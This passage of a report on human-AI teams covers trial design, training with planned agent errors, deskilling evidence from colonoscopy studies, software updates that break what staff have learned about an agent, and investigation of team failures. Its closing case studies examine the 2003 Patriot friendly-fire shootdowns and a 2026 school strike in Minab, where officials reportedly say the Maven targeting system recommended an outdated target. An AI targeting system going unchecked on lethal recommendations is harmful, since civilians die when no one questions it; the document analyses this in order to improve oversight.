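Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5, so 9,000 patients would provide about as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

The researchers should also decide in advance what would make them stop early. If they check the results five times and stop as soon as one check is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14 per cent. MASAI had one planned safety analysis, after about 80,000 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening had by then found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The MASAI researchers had set the lowest acceptable rate at three per 1,000, which is so far below normal that only a very large drop in detection would have crossed it.

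In Kenya, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. The trial had no formal rule for stopping early if the tool proved effective. The organisers considered extending the trial to study hospital admissions and deaths, but decided against it because detecting a modest difference could take more than 100,000 patients.

Some events should pause a trial the same day, whatever the statistics show. They include alerts that fail to appear, an unannounced update to the model, and any action outside the agent's permissions.

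### Command and disaster response

No comparable randomised trial seems to have been published for an agent in a working military or disaster headquarters. The Copenhagen trial comes closest, because there are thousands of emergency calls to study, and researchers can later confirm from a registry which patients had a cardiac arrest. The Air Force's DASH events and the AtomicOrchid games used simulated problems and few teams.

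Large floods and battles are rare, and no two are alike. Headquarters staff work as one team, so a trial would usually have to randomise whole headquarters. Suppose 20 headquarters each handle 50 incidents, and the correlation between incidents in the same headquarters is 0.1. The design effect is then 5.9, so the 1,000 incidents provide about as much information as 170 independent ones. Commanders may also refuse to let chance decide who gets a tool they believe in, and armed forces keep many of their results secret.

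Routine work would be easier to study. A disaster agency could randomly choose the shifts on which an agent sorts drone images or matches trucks to requests for supplies, then compare delays and mistakes on shifts with and without the agent. It could also roll out the agent across its regional headquarters in random order.

Silent running is possible even in a major flood. The headquarters can timestamp and store the agent's proposals and later compare them with what the crews found. But if the agent proposed a sector that no crew searched, the headquarters may never learn whether the proposal was good. Proposals from a targeting agent have the same problem if nobody acts on them.

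## Training the team and keeping its skills

A trial measures a team only as it was at the time. Afterwards, new people join, experienced members get less practice at the work the agent has taken over, and the vendor updates the software. Someone has to train the team before it starts and keep checking that it can do the job with and without the agent.

### What members have to learn

*Cognitive Readiness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues, 2026) reviews 192 articles and names five competencies for working with an agent. The examples here are invented.

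| Competency | What it might mean on a ward |
|---|---|
| **Communication** | A nurse asks the agent which blood result it used and when the laboratory took it, because the answer could expose a mistake. |
| **Coordination** | The team knows who checks the agent's drug advice and who tells the others if it is wrong. |
| **Adaptability** | The team can finish treating a patient by hand if the agent stops halfway. |
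| **Trust calibration** | Staff know which patients the agent tends to get wrong, and check those themselves. |
| **Metacognitive awareness** (judging one's own thinking) | A doctor notices that she accepted the last five suggestions without reading them. |

The list is a sensible but unproven syllabus. It comes from a narrative review of 192 articles, which does not combine results statistically, and the review's summary does not give the number of experiments among them. Tremblay and colleagues say that differences in method prevent clear conclusions, and that researchers have not fully worked out how to measure the last two competencies. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, an earlier review that accepted only empirical studies, found 76, and training was only one of the six kinds of variable those studies examined.

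Working together may not be enough to train a human-AI team. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams gained more from repeated sessions than teams with an AI member did, although the "AI" was actually a human expert posing as one.

### Training with disruptions

In *perturbation training*, the trainer blocks a team's usual way of coordinating, for instance by cutting a radio channel, so that members have to find another way. In 2010, Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen compared this method with practising a fixed procedure and with learning each other's jobs, using 26 all-human crews who flew simulated drones. In three later missions, the crews met events they had not practised. The perturbation-trained crews did significantly better than the others in two of these missions, and the crews that had practised a fixed procedure adapted worst.

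The closest evidence for human-agent crews comes from Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*. They trained 30 drone crews, each with two participants and an "agent" secretly played by a researcher, and then made the automation and the agent fail during missions. Crews that had practised exchanging information at the right time photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. Because the failures came after the training, the study did not directly test perturbation training.

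### Training with the agent's errors

Johnson and colleagues taught another group of crews about the agent's shortcomings. These crews' trust held up better over time, but they performed no better than crews with ordinary training. In the plant simulation described earlier, people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more thoroughly, but each worked alone. A crew member who spots an error also has to tell the right person in time, and learning about the agent doesn't teach that. It therefore makes sense to combine the two methods and have the team practise responding together to the agent's real mistakes.

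### One exercise, from briefing to debriefing

This invented exercise for an emergency department takes a little over an hour. The team consists of a doctor, a pharmacist and two nurses, Dina and Karl. The agent reads patients' records, suggests treatment and orders blood tests. The trainer has prepared its output in advance.

1. **Briefing (10 minutes).** The trainer warns that the agent may be right, wrong or unavailable, without saying when. The team looks at two mistakes it has made in this hospital, and agrees who will check its drug advice.
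2. **First patient (10 minutes).** The agent correctly suggests sepsis, which the doctor had not considered. The team passes if the doctor checks the suggestion and acts on it.
3. **Second patient (10 minutes).** The agent recommends a penicillin. The only record of the patient's allergy is a scanned letter that the agent cannot read and only the pharmacist has opened. The team passes if the pharmacist warns the others before a nurse gives the drug.
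4. **Third patient (10 minutes).** The agent freezes after ordering two of four blood tests. The team has to find out which two, order the rest and carry on by hand.
5. **Debriefing (15 minutes).** Before any discussion, everyone writes down what they thought the agent had done when it froze. The trainer compares the answers with the log, reveals the planted error, and asks who first had doubts and whom they told.
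6. **Second attempt (10 minutes).** The team changes one of its rules and repeats the part that went worst, with a different patient.

If Karl had doubts about the penicillin but said nothing, the team needs an easier way to speak up, and another lecture on the agent's limits won't help. Testing the same people a month later with new errors would show whether they had learned anything lasting.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

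Even a well-trained team may lose skills once the agent does part of the work. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

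In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopy. They then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues later used the centres' records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

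| Examinations without AI | Before AI came into use | After AI came into use |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 795 | 648 |
| **At least one adenoma found** | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| **Adenomas per examination** | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| **Advanced adenomas per examination** | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| **Cancers found** | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The other differences were not significant. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

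Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that busier, more tired doctors might find fewer growths. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

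The examinations *with* AI give another reason for caution. Their detection rate was 25.3 per cent, also below the 28.4 per cent from before the software was introduced, although the difference was not significant. A heavier workload or different patients would lower detection both with and without AI, but so would doctors searching less carefully, so this figure can't show which explanation is right.

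The five female doctors did about a quarter of the examinations but account for roughly two thirds of the fall. Their rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could easily be chance. An unusually high rate tends to come down by itself, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the centres that started highest.

### What later studies found

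In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal, which was not a significant change.

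This contradicts the Polish result less than it seems to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when Pedersen and colleagues tested them again, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on some days and not others. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also excluded the smallest polyps. If doctors accustomed to AI mainly miss tiny growths, the Polish detection rate would fall and the Norwegian one would not. This would also fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland.

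*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is closer to the Polish situation, because one centre put AI in half its examination rooms and kept using both kinds of room. Detection without AI did not decline across 4,712 matched patients over three years. However, three years of extra practice could have hidden a small loss. On the evidence as a whole, a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors looks doubtful, but a short-term drop on days without AI is quite possible.

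Such a drop would not necessarily make AI harmful overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If doctors gain 8.1 points with AI and lose 6.0 without it, patients as a group benefit as long as AI is used in more than 43 per cent of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors in those trials had also become worse without AI, which would exaggerate its benefit. If those doctors had already lost 6.0 points, the real gain is only 2.1, and AI has to be used in more than 74 per cent of examinations. Hospitals therefore have good reason to measure how well their staff perform without AI before introducing it.

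### Skills that trainees never acquire

*Deskilling* means losing an ability through lack of independent practice. A trainee who has always worked with an agent may never have acquired the ability, in which case a refresher course can't restore it.

The Norwegian study included seven less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Their rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent after its removal. But some of these doctors did few examinations in the last period, and once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, hardly any of the improvement from the first period to the last remained (odds ratio 1.03, 95 per cent interval 0.79 to 1.34). That figure does not allow for the patients being older in the last period. The AI apparently helped these doctors without teaching them much. On average 17 months passed between the two periods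 without AI, long enough for learners to improve, but no comparison group trained without AI, so the study can't show whether AI slowed their learning.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combined five trials with 3,158 patients, also found that AI helps while it is on. The paper calls the effect on trainees' later performance without AI the priority for future research. Until someone has studied this, a hospital should make trainees pass a test without the agent before they use it routinely. Because trainees, unlike experienced staff, have no earlier results of their own for comparison, the pass mark has to come from people who trained before the agent arrived.

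### Why a better agent can make a worse team

Staff learn where an agent fails, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who has learned over a year to trust an AI's predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces the AI with a version that is 98 per cent accurate instead of 95, but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and acts on the wrong predictions.

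The invented figures below show how large the effect can be. A nurse knows that the old agent is always wrong about patients on dialysis and always right about everyone else. She assesses the 200 dialysis patients herself, getting 180 right, and follows the agent for the other 800. After the agent is updated, she continues to divide the patients in the same way.

| | Old agent right | New agent right | Team right before | Team right after |
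|---|---|---|---|---|
| **800 other patients** | 800 | 700 | 800 | 700 |
| **200 dialysis patients** | 0 | 150 | 180 | 180 |
| **All 1,000** | 800 | 850 | 980 | 880 |

The agent has improved by 5 percentage points and the team has got worse by 10. Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

Here it is 700 ÷ 800, or 0.875. A score of 1 would mean that the update had introduced no new errors.

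They tested the idea in an online game, in which paid participants judged 150 objects with an AI's advice. For each object, participants could accept the advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no reward. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. Compared with no update, participants did better if the new version made no new kinds of error and worse if it did, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. The game required no medical or military expertise, so it shows that the effect exists but not how large it would be on a hospital ward.

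Ordinary retraining can produce many new errors. When Bansal and colleagues retrained one model that predicts deaths in hospital on 5,000 cases instead of 200, its accuracy measure rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors more heavily during training. In these experiments a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but very high compatibility could reduce it a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the update to each user. This could suit people who work alone, but on a ward it might leave two nurses with agents that fail on different patients.

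### A maintenance routine

In a letter replying to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled "AI-off" practice in simulation or routine work. They expect people to practise less at whatever a reliable tool does for them, and consider this safe only if the hospital preserves the skills staff need when the tool is missing or wrong. Practising in simulation avoids withholding a useful agent from real patients. A disaster headquarters could run an occasional quiet shift by hand, and a battle staff could switch its agent off during an exercise. None of these studies shows how often people need such practice, so the team has to choose an interval and shorten it if results fall.

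Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. Hospitals need a third record, of the agent's own answers, because a team that catches the agent's errors can mask its failure for months. Individual scores often vary too much by chance to be useful. Reliably detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent takes about 820 examinations in each period, and the Polish doctors averaged about 40. A hospital can use these audits to track whole departments, and test individuals on a fixed set of recorded cases.

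Before each update, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same saved cases and list every new error. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the hospital should run the old version twice to see how many "new" errors are due to chance. A short notice to staff may be enough if the remaining errors are minor, but if any could kill a patient, the team should practise handling them before the update goes live.

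The hospital also needs to decide beforehand when it will withdraw the agent. Suppose staff missed 10 per cent of urgent cases before the agent arrived and now miss 5 per cent. Each month reviewers check 100 urgent cases, and the hospital withdraws the agent if the team has missed ten or more. If the true miss rate stays at 5 per cent, the hospital has about a 29 per cent chance of withdrawing a good agent within a year. If the rate has climbed back to 10 per cent, a monthly check has only a 55 per cent chance of leading to withdrawal. It would be better to hide the agent's advice after one bad month while somebody investigates, and to withdraw the agent if they find a fault they cannot quickly fix.

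Withdrawing an AI agent is safe only if the staff can still do the work without it. If the audit without AI shows that staff miss 15 per cent of urgent cases, removing an agent whose miss rate has risen to 10 per cent would increase the number of missed cases. The hospital should therefore require the vendor to keep the previous version available, and call in extra experienced staff while the others practise.

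## Investigating failures of the whole team

Withdrawing an agent after an accident may protect the next patient, but it doesn't explain what went wrong. An investigator has to work out how the people, the agents and the records they relied on produced the result together. A court may also have to decide who is guilty, but it is better to keep that separate from the investigation, because people who fear prosecution tend to say less.

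### A procedure in four steps

1. *Build the timeline.* Use logs, recordings and saved screens to put events in order. For each important fact, note when it became true, when somebody recorded it and when each team member could first have seen it. The timeline may have to begin years before the accident.
2. *Establish who and what knew each fact.* Include agents and databases as well as people, and note who could retrieve the fact at the time.
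3. *Find each check that could have stopped the event.* Include optional checks and any that the organisation had recently dropped.
4. *Ask why each check did not stop it.* Perhaps nobody carried it out, or the person doing it lacked the information, time or authority. The check may also have relied on the same faulty record as the one before it.

In an invented case, a pharmacist opens a scanned letter at 9:10 that says a patient is allergic to penicillin. At 9:15 the agent, which cannot read scans, displays "no allergies recorded", and at 9:25 Dina gives the patient penicillin. The pharmacist had known about the allergy for 15 minutes, but did not know that anyone was considering penicillin. Dina took the agent's message to mean that the patient had no allergies, and she could not ask the patient, who was unconscious. The hospital could have the agent list the documents it has not read,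 and have the pharmacist enter every allergy where the agent will find it.

The investigator also needs to save the agent's version, instructions and inputs on the first day, before an update makes its behaviour impossible to reproduce. If the agent gives good advice when the case is rerun with the allergy in the record, the main fault lies in how information reached it. If the agent is a language model, the investigator should rerun the case many times, since one good answer may be luck.

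### Why "human error" and "AI error" explain little

Both labels would be accurate in Dina's case, because she gave the wrong drug and the agent's message was misleading. But if the hospital only retrained Dina or asked the vendor to reword the message, the next scanned allergy letter would still go unread.

Sidney Dekker argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006) that an error is a symptom of deeper trouble and the place to start investigating. An investigator can test this by showing other nurses the same screens without revealing the outcome. If most of them also give the penicillin, replacing Dina won't make the ward safer.

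This does not excuse everybody. Someone may have ignored a clear warning, or a manager may have removed a check knowing the danger. The procedure helps find such people, who are often far from the final action.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches missiles to destroy them. Its computer classifies targets largely by how they fly. In semi-automatic mode an operator orders each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

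During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, though nobody was hurt.

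The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported on the first shootdown in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). As the Tornado descended, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

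The crew then checked for an identification signal. Allied aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query, but the Tornado's did not reply, probably because of a fault. The battery could have queried it in a second, unencrypted mode if somebody had loaded the codes. That might not have helped if the aircraft's equipment had lost power, but an investigator should record both problems, because fixing one would not fix the other. The lack of a reply was also poor evidence of an enemy, since a missile and a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter both fail to answer.

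The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the better picture of the air traffic that people elsewhere had. They had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and concentrated on generic threats rather than recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a missile.

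The Hornet shootdown went differently, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the computers displayed an incoming ballistic missile, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's wider record in its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005). Patriot had succeeded in all nine of its engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles. Counting the two allied aircraft, almost a fifth of its 11 targets were friendly. The task force criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units and Patriot's largely automatic operation. Automation suited a heavy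 missile attack, but in 2003 there were few enemy missiles and many allied aircraft in the sky.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of up to 60 Patriot units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If a unit wrongly fired in only one of every million observations, three million observations would still lead to three shootdowns on average. Sepsis alerts have the same problem on wards where few patients have sepsis.

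John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, examined the period before the war in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army had neither fixed the software problem nor prepared crews for it. Crews learned drills by rote. Hawley argued that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated, even if the crew can formally overrule it.

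The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control of major actions, which required new software, displays and training. The Army made changes in all three areas, but Hawley was still dissatisfied with the training in 2017. His doubts seem justified, because a crew with better controls for holding fire also needs to learn when to use them.

### The strike on the school in Minab

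On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The physical evidence strongly suggests that the United States fired them. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that accurate guided weapons had hit the site, not stray missiles. Just Security reports that experts judged fragments from the scene consistent with the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that no other country in the war appears to operate.

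A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. It said the US had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It also concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The report is not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. By June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, according to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties.

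Public sources also show that the building had been a school for years. It stood on land that once belonged to the base. Military Times cites Amnesty International's finding that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, and a Reuters investigation that found the school had its own website. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.

The number of deaths remains uncertain, and the Associated Press (2026) wrote in July that there had been no final accounting. In April the prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Airwars counts at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and *AI Plays Major Role in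 the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives more than 170.

### What unnamed officials say about the checks

Most of the evidence about the targeting team comes from anonymous officials describing a Pentagon inquiry. Bloomberg interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials for its September 2026 investigation, which NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises in detail. Their account concerns Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. It incorporates Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

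The table applies the third and fourth steps of the procedure to the officials' account.

| Check | What officials say happened | Why it did not stop the strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Updating the main intelligence database** | The site stayed listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. | Investigators were still examining this. |
| **An analyst's note from 2019** | The analyst had noticed changes at the site and recorded them. | The note was in a system with no connection to the main database. |
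| **Maven** | It recommended the site as a target for the first day. | Its input included the wrong listing. Some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. |
| **Review by analysts, lawyers and commanders** | They remained confident that the site was military. | They apparently relied on the same listing. |
| **Review by civilian-harm specialists** | None of them looked at the site. | The review was optional, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. |

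The long chain of reviewers offered less protection than it seemed to. If five reviewers each independently miss 20 per cent of wrong targets, only about one in 3,100 gets past all five. If all five consult the same wrong listing, the fifth adds almost no protection beyond the first. The New Indian Express similarly writes, in its account of Bloomberg's findings, that the same wrong assumption survived several stages of review.

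Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes another weakness. Reviewers would normally look over a planned target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seemed odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did so here. But if people were relying on Maven to flag problems, and the image comparison ran only after a person had doubts, nothing would have prompted the check.

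The work was also rushed. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Officials told Bloomberg that failed negotiations had left only days to assess and approve the targets. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon special counsel, distinguished this haste from decisions made under attack, because the US had chosen when to begin. Still, haste cannot explain why the listing was wrong to begin with. The analyst's note was about seven years old, and another week of reviewing the same listing might have changed nothing, though using that week to obtain new images could have helped.

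Other reporting supports Bloomberg's interviews on the cuts to civilian-harm staff. Military Times, citing Politico, reported in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection by about 90 per cent. It is less certain whether a full team would have examined this site, since nobody had to consult the team.

A Los Angeles Times report, summarised by The Decoder, also names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. This is only modest corroboration, because reporters at the two newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people. According to NDTV, the New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2018, which already showed the school's playground. The officials may have had an older image, or they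 may have looked at the right building without recognising it as a school.

### What remains in dispute

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The officials said that some staff expected Maven to find such problems. Both accounts can be true, in which case the team had assigned a vital check to software whose maker had never agreed to provide it. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms. Writing a work agreement and testing it with an outdated target would have exposed the misunderstanding.

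Albergotti's sources, who are former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blame people and old data. Albergotti adds that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can search far more information, and that even an internet search would have turned up the school. This is a good argument for having software search for schools, but a less convincing defence of the system in use, which apparently did not do so. Nobody has published a test of how many real schools such a search would find among 1,000 targets, or how many false warnings it would produce.

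It is also unclear how much Claude contributed, though Maven's logs could settle this. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that it is uncertain whether the military used Maven with Claude for this attack.

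The reported failure at Minab was that nobody questioned a site already on the list. Accuracy figures do not help much in investigating this, because they measure how well Maven and human analysts recognise objects in images. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people make the final decisions about what to attack. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry, and even if he is right, it remains unclear what that person knew.

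According to Reuters, the UN mission said the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an outdated listing. Both accounts could be true if planners believed the commander was in a building they took to be military. But old intelligence about a building and fresh intelligence about a person would have gone through different checks, so an investigator would need the original reports.

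### What has changed since the strike

Palantir has reportedly added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This could catch another outdated listing, but only if the function can read the system that contains the contradictory note. Staff may rely on Maven more once they know about this function, so the military should test the function with known errors and tell staff how many it misses.

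In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was expanding its use of AI. In March it made Maven an official programme and set September as the target for adoption across the services. In June a presidential memorandum called for deploying new models within a month. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for not specifying which office must ensure that the models are reliable.

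Others have had little chance to learn from the inquiry. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources, and officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. Yet advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has a similar requirement.

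### Comparing the two cases

In both cases, the wider organisation held information that might have saved lives. The Patriot crew needed the air traffic picture within a minute, which required a working data link. The Minab planners apparently needed a note that had been available for years, so they needed a connected database and someone responsible for correcting old entries. A faster link to the same database would still have given them the wrong listing.

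The teams also seem to have relied on their software in different ways. The Patriot crew acted on a wrong classification. At Minab, if the officials are right, staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Training people to question what a system displays would help with the first problem but could easily miss the second, so they also need to know what the system never checks.

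Having the authority to stop the attack was not enough in either case. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but had little time and no clear sign of a mistake. In the Hornet shootdown, according to Scharre, automatic mode removed the last decision without the officer intending it. The reviewers of the Minab target had days to object, but apparently saw no reason to. They had the power to intervene but lacked the knowledge that, as discussed earlier, effective oversight also requires.

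Neither case shows whether automation makes such operations safer or more dangerous overall. A slower Patriot might have spared both aircraft but let a ballistic missile through. American forces carried out about 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. One thoroughly reported disaster does not show how many other targets were wrong, or how many mistakes Maven or its users caught. Planners working without Maven might have hit the same school from the same list.

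The military could find out more by checking a random sample of its target list, including targets that reviewers rejected, against new images and local records. The sample has to be large, because even if analysts rechecked 300 of 1,000 sites and found no mistakes, the full list could still contain about eight at the 95 per cent confidence level.
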